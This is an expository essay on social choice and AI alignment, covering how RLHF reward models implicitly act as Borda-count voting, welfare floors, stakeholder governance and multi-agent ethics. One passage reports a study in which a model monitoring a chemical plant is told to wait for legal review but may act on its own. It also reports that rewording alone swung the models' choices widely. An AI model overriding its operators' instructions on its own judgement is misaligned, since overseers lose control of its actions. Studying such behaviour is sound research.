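Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, also combine many people's judgements, usually without calling it a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers to the same question. The developers fit a second program, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices by scoring each answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

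Suppose a patient asks a hospital's chatbot about an untested antibiotic. Answer A advises her against it, answer B explains the risks and leaves the choice to her, and answer C tells her to ask a doctor. Sixty per cent of raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers. But B wins under the Borda count, which here gives 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second. The average scores are 1.4 for B, 1.2 for A and 0.4 for C.

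The usual reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that a rater prefers an answer with score *r* to one with score *s* with probability 1/(1 + e^(*s* − *r*)). If we fit it to these raters, with C's score set at 0, B scores about 1.55, ahead of the majority's favourite, A, at about 1.24.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Share that the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
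| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores can reproduce the middle column, because the formula treats the raters as sharing one opinion and sometimes making mistakes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, give a short proof that the fitted scores must follow the Borda ranking. At the best fit, a small change to any one score no longer helps, which means that each answer's average predicted share equals its average actual share. For A, the actual shares are 0.60 and 0.60 and the predicted shares are 0.42 and 0.78, and both pairs add up to 1.2. A higher score always brings a higher average predicted share, so answers with higher scores also have higher average actual shares. An answer's average actual share is its Borda score, apart from a change of scale.

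The mathematics is much older than chatbots. Ernst Zermelo published the central equation in 1929 in a paper about tournament results, and Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell restated the result for human feedback in 2023. The proof makes four assumptions:

- It concerns a single question with a fixed pool of answers, and the Borda score measures each answer against that pool.
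- The developers know exactly what share of raters prefers each answer to each other answer.
- The reward model can give any answer any score, whatever scores the others have.
- A best set of finite scores exists. If everyone preferred one answer to all the others, raising its score would always improve the fit.

Real training meets none of these exactly, so the result describes a tendency. The tendency need not be bad. B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40 per cent of the raters, and a hospital might reasonably want its chatbot to avoid answers that many patients would hate. Critics reply that the Borda count rewards bland answers. A more serious complaint is that developers may not know they have chosen a voting rule. Many first replace the raters' labels for each pair with the majority's verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, this apparently harmless cleaning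 of the data turns the method into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests and B wins one, so A now comes first.

Training can also magnify small differences in score. If the language model was equally likely to give A or B before training, then under the standard formula it will afterwards give B e^(0.305*β*) times as often as A, where *β* measures how hard the developers push towards high scores. This ratio is about 1.4 when *β* is 1 and about 21 when *β* is 10, at which point patients will hardly ever see the answer that most raters preferred.

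### Copies, shared features and strength of feeling

The Borda ranking depends on which answers are in the pool, and language models often produce many wordings of the same answer. Suppose the pool contains four near-identical versions of A, and raters split evenly between any two of them. Each version then scores 3 × 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.7, while B scores 4 × 0.4 + 1 = 2.6, so A now wins although no rater's preferences have changed. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others in the pool. They proved that it works if raters' preferences change smoothly from one answer to a similar one. But someone still has to choose how to measure similarity, which determines whether a curt refusal and a refusal with reasons count as the same answer.

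A different failure arises when answers cannot each have their own score. In practice, a reward model scores answers by features that they share. In the extreme case, a model that could use only length would learn to score long answers higher if raters usually preferred them, even above a short answer that every rater preferred. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, each of a broad class of standard fitting methods can go against a unanimous preference. Their theorem does not show how common such cases are. Halpern and colleagues add that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but they regard respect for it as a minimum that every standard voting rule meets.

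Comparisons also give little information about how much an answer matters to people. If half the raters choose A and half choose B, they may all be indifferent, or they may be two camps that strongly disagree. Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang worked out how much welfare a developer can lose because of this. They assume that each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose according to Bradley and Terry's formula, with their utilities multiplied by a number *η*. The larger *η* is, the more reliably people choose what they prefer. If each person makes only one comparison, then for large *η* no method can guarantee more than roughly 2/*η* of the best achievable average utility, and the usual method can do worse.

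More reliable raters make the guarantee weaker, because someone who always picks her favourite answer doesn't reveal how much more she values it. If she hesitates between two answers, the developers can tell that they are close in value to her. Asking each person for a second comparison can help a great deal, because the developers can then see which opinions go together. Under some further assumptions, this is enough to work out what types of people there are and how many belong to each.

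### Choosing the rule deliberately

One alternative to scoring answers is to treat the choice as a contest between two language models. In Nash learning from human feedback, developers look for a model whose answers raters prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other model. If majorities form a cycle, as in the hospital's drugs committee, the model chooses by lottery, and with three equal majorities of two to one it would give each answer a third of the time. If one answer beats all the others, the model always gives that answer. In the chatbot example this would be A, so 40 per cent of patients would get the answer they like least. Gölz and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, this method achieves the best possible guarantee on average utility, but the guarantee does not protect any particular person.

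Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer a way to add such protection. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the same known features, with different weights for different people, and that developers know roughly which choices the machine will face. One list of numbers, called the machine's impact, then summarises how its behaviour affects everyone. It records how much of each feature the machine delivers on average, compared with a machine that chooses at random. The change in a person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by her weight for that feature. This calculation is simple enough that a computer can find the behaviour with the highest total welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen floor.

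Suppose a machine repeatedly chooses between two ways of answering. Compared with the second, the first gives nine people 1 more unit of utility each and a tenth person 6 fewer. Always choosing the first yields the highest total, 1.5 units more on average than choosing at random with equal odds, but leaves the tenth person 3 units worse off than random choice would. If nobody may lose more than 1 unit relative to random choice, the machine can choose the first way at most two-thirds of the time, and the total gain falls to 0.5. If nobody may lose anything, the gain disappears.

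The researchers found a similar pattern using the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. Some people did worse than under random choice, both when the machine maximised total welfare and when it learned from pooled feedback. A floor prevented losses beyond the chosen level but lowered average welfare. Most of this reduction came from a few people whose floors limited what the machine could do for everyone else. The designer must therefore decide whether a person with very unusual preferences has a right that others should give up some welfare to respect, or is more like a voter who can lose.

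Wojtowicz and colleagues also compare a machine trained on pooled feedback with one that picks a random rater for every choice and copies what that rater would do. The two have the same average effect on each person if the trained machine faces the same mix of choices in use as in training. This fits the Borda result, because an answer's Borda score is its chance of winning when a random rater compares it with a random alternative. So whoever recruits the raters decides how much power each kind of person has over the machine.

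When a machine copies a random rater, nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences, provided each rater's share of the choices is fixed beforehand. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, since it applies only to rules without lotteries. But the procedure ignores how strongly people feel. If the tenth person stood to lose 20 units instead of 6, the machine would still answer in the first way nine times out of ten, even though total welfare would be highest if it never did.

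### Whether fairness to all is impossible

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) write in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* that fair alignment with several stakeholders in a single system is "impossible as such". Alignment means making an AI system follow human norms, values or intentions. They attribute the result to another 2026 paper, by Daan Henselmans, Arno Libert and two colleagues. They also say that paradoxes like Sen's, in which Lewd and Prude disagree about who should read a book, cannot arise if every stakeholder prefers the same option and every relevant authority permits it.

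Such a result is less alarming if one of its conditions is easy to give up. Many people, for example, would think it fair to escape Sen's paradox by ignoring Prude's preferences about what Lewd reads. The claim is also about a single system. A hospital could let patients choose between a chatbot that gives advice and one that only explains the options, but it could not offer such a choice for a policy that has to cover every ward.

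Libert and colleagues then tested whether language models act consistently enough to carry out any policy at all. In one of their three scenarios, a model monitors a chemical plant and detects a leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but there are signs that waiting will cause serious harm. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, and added versions in which everyone concerned agreed on what the model should do. They ran 10,500 trials on each of nine leading models.

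No model behaved coherently in all three scenarios, which were scripted choices between two actions. With the stakes held constant, rewording alone could change how often a model took a particular action by up to 99 percentage points. Libert and colleagues conclude that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to such agents. That seems too strong, since a system can be unreliable in some situations and still follow a policy in others. But their results are a good reason to test what a machine does after training as well as the rule its developers meant it to follow. Language models can apply words like "lie" far more flexibly than Greene and colleagues could have expected in 2016, but they may still make opposite decisions when the same case is described differently.

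### What no aggregation rule settles

An aggregation rule needs a list of people and some information about each of them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system as a function that takes a question and the stated preferences of the system's stakeholders and returns an answer. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises school pupils about university courses. The stakeholders are the educational authorities, the parents' associations and eight universities, each of which wants the chatbot to promote its own agenda. If all ten had equal votes, the universities could always outvote the other two. The pupils who ask the questions have the most at stake, but they are not among the stakeholders.

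Bachmann and colleagues do not always recommend equal votes, because people whom a decision affects more may deserve more weight. They point out that a system can treat all stakeholders equally by ignoring them all. They also consider decisions made before the system gives any answers, such as whether to build it, what data to use and what level of bias would rule out its release. To set a numerical limit, for example, stakeholders could each propose a figure and adopt the median, so that nobody gains influence by naming an extreme one. They suggest that a democratic body, perhaps a council with expert advisers, should decide how much weight each stakeholder gets. But someone has to decide who sits on the council, and putting that to a vote would again raise the question of whose votes should count for how much. In practice, an existing institution with some accepted authority, such as a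 legislature or a hospital board, has to make the first decision.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes a related point using a framework from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent, as a shareholder does to a manager. An AI system may have a precisely stated goal and be open to inspection, yet serve one set of principals at the expense of others. LaCroix's example is software that uses arrest records to predict crime. Even a perfectly fair vote among police departments would not solve two problems with this software. Arrests are a poor substitute for crime, because they also reflect where the police have looked, and the people most affected by the predictions have the least opportunity to correct them.

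Even when designers consult the right people, they can measure the wrong thing. Noothigattu and colleagues make this criticism of a parallel project on kidney transplants, in which Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people to compare eight types of patient and used the answers to rank possible sets of transplants. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 per cent of the time, one could give the young patient nine times the weight. But it does not follow that saving her is worth nine times as much, because nearly everyone might only slightly prefer to save her.

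Designers must also decide which principles no vote may override. The welfare floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose are one way to build in such principles, but they protect only what the chosen features record. If no feature represents consent, a machine can keep every patient above the floor while treating some against their will. The mathematics also doesn't determine how high the floor should be. Scanlon might set it to protect anyone with a serious complaint, however much this burdens people with smaller ones, while Harsanyi would object to any floor that lowered total welfare.

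### Agreements in place of votes

*The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) proposes combining stakeholders' norms through formal argument instead of counting supporters. Its program builds arguments from each stakeholder's norms and, if they conflict, tries three methods in order. It first checks how the existing arguments affect each other, since one may already defeat another. If that fails, it combines what the stakeholders know and accept, which may produce new arguments. As a last resort, it applies rules about whose view takes precedence in the circumstances.

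Suppose the pharmacist's norms forbid giving an untested drug without consent, while the doctor's norms require the most effective treatment. If the patients' representative knows that the patient consented yesterday, pooling the stakeholders' information removes the conflict, whereas counting votes would not have revealed the consent. But if the patient never consented, the outcome depends on the rules of precedence, so whoever writes those rules determines which norm prevails.

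*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that lets people refuse an agreement too far from their own views. Each person rates the options by several values, such as safety and tradition, and says how important each value is to her. She also states how far she would move from her ratings and from her ranking of the values. Programs acting for these people then repeatedly adjust their positions towards those of their neighbours in a network, and break a connection when it would take someone beyond her limit. People may end up in several groups, each with its own agreement.

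In one of their examples, four friends choose between travelling by private car and sharing a car. They rate the safety of the private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 7, and they give safety 20, 60, 30 and 40 per cent of the total importance. The more a friend cares about a value, the larger the penalty for moving away from that friend's rating. The penalty for a move from 3 to 4 is (1/0.4)² = 6.25 for the second friend but only (1/0.7)² ≈ 2.04 for the third. The single rating with the lowest total penalty across the four friends is about 3.1. This suits the second and third friends, but the first, who gave a rating of 7, might well refuse it and travel separately.

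Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to data from a public consultation and a European survey of values. They report much higher utilities for individuals than under methods that seek one agreement for everyone, as one would expect, since people who may form several groups can stay closer to their own views. People also benefit under the method from claiming to care a great deal about a particular value, but they must then claim to care less about the others, because the percentages add up to 100.

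The main limitation is that many decisions have to be the same for everyone. Friends can travel separately, but in the two-ward outbreak, doctors who make separate agreements may achieve nothing. A stakeholder who can refuse every agreement can sometimes protect herself from a majority, but she will also sometimes block the only policy that works. The Jiminy advisor avoids this deadlock by letting someone's view take precedence, which the decentralised method avoids by allowing people to separate.

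### Machines that decide together

All these designs concern one decision or one system. In *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (2020), Pradeep Murukannaiah, Nirav Ajmeri, Catholijn Jonker and Munindar Singh complained that research on AI ethics dealt mostly with individual agents, such as a car facing a version of the trolley problem or an algorithm that makes biased decisions. They argued that ethics inherently concerns several agents, and proposed modelling whole systems in which each program acts for a person or an organisation and ethical problems arise from how these parties treat one another.

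Better aggregation inside each machine would not solve such problems. Suppose two hospitals use programs to order a scarce antibiotic, and each program combines the judgements of its own doctors and patients perfectly. Both programs may still stockpile the drug, although both sets of patients would be safer if the hospitals shared it. The programs face the same problem as Parfit's two parents. A rule for sharing the antibiotic would have to bind both hospitals, so neither hospital's stakeholders can adopt it alone.

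Machines have some advantages over Whiff and Poof. Harsanyi had to assume that all utilitarians follow the same strategy, but two copies of one program do so by design, apart from any randomness in their choices. If both should press their buttons, each can work out that the other will. If only one should press, copies that receive identical information may both press or both refrain, though a designer can prevent this by giving them different serial numbers and a rule about which goes first. These solutions depend on a common design, so programs from rival companies would need some way to establish that the other is willing to cooperate, which is also the hardest step in Regan's procedure for people.

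Another possibility is to have several language models discuss a case. Anita Keshmirian, Razan Baltaji and colleagues studied this in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025). Six models judged well-known moral dilemmas, either alone or after discussing them in groups of two or three. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person to help others, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable in a group than alone.

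People's judgements move in the same direction when they deliberate in groups, but apparently because they become more sensitive to outcomes, whereas the groups of models became either less sensitive to norms or more impartial. The strength of the effect varied with the model, the prompts and the mix of models in the group. Because the models were rating imaginary cases, the experiment gives little indication of how they would act with real tools. Nobody can simply look up the right answers to such dilemmas, so a shift towards utilitarian judgements is not evidence that discussion made the models better or worse at moral reasoning.

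The finding still matters for the design of systems like the one Greene and colleagues imagined, in which some agents apply simple rules, others estimate costs and benefits, and the system acts on a weighted combination of their verdicts. If the agents discuss a case before giving their verdicts, the balance between rules and consequences may change even though the weights stay the same. A developer could preserve that balance by collecting the verdicts before any discussion, but the verdicts would then not reflect anything the agents might have learned from one another.

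### Theory, engineering and politics

Correcting several of the faults in present systems requires no new moral theory. A system may choose an answer because the pool contains four copies of it, reject what every rater prefers, or change its decision when a report of a chemical leak is reworded. Nobody thinks a system should do any of these things, and moral philosophers have nothing useful to add about how to train a reward model that avoids them. Ranking a million timetables is also mainly a computational problem.

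Comparing people's welfare involves a disputed inference, even when it looks like a technical step. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate people's utilities from their choices, using Bradley and Terry's formula. Someone who chooses consistently gets larger estimates than someone who wavers, and so counts for more when the machine adds up their welfare. She may care more, or just be more decisive. More data would make the measure of her consistency more accurate, but wouldn't show what it means for her well-being. Harsanyi and his critics disagreed about this kind of inference decades ago, and a developer who adds up the numbers takes a side, knowingly or not.

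Moral theories disagree about how a machine should serve several stakeholders. Scanlon, Rawls and Harsanyi each offer a developer definite advice on how high to set a welfare floor, but their advice differs. The gap in theory is clearer when machines interact. A developer whose program serves one hospital's patients needs to know how far the program may go for them at the expense of another hospital's patients, and what it should do if the other hospital's program stops sharing. Regan's theory answers such questions for agents who all want the best overall result, but it gives less help when a program has a special duty to its own patients.

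LaCroix argues that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance rather than of engineering alone. The argument is persuasive on who counts as a stakeholder, who recruits the raters and who may change the rules later. A philosopher can argue that pupils should have a say in a system that advises them, but she has no authority to give them one. Wojtowicz and colleagues also leave it to governance to decide who should set the floors and weights, while noting that the choice of raters already sets such weights when feedback is pooled. Patients can at least object to a floor that a hospital states openly, but if their chatbot learned from pooled feedback, they would first have to find out that a voting rule was involved.
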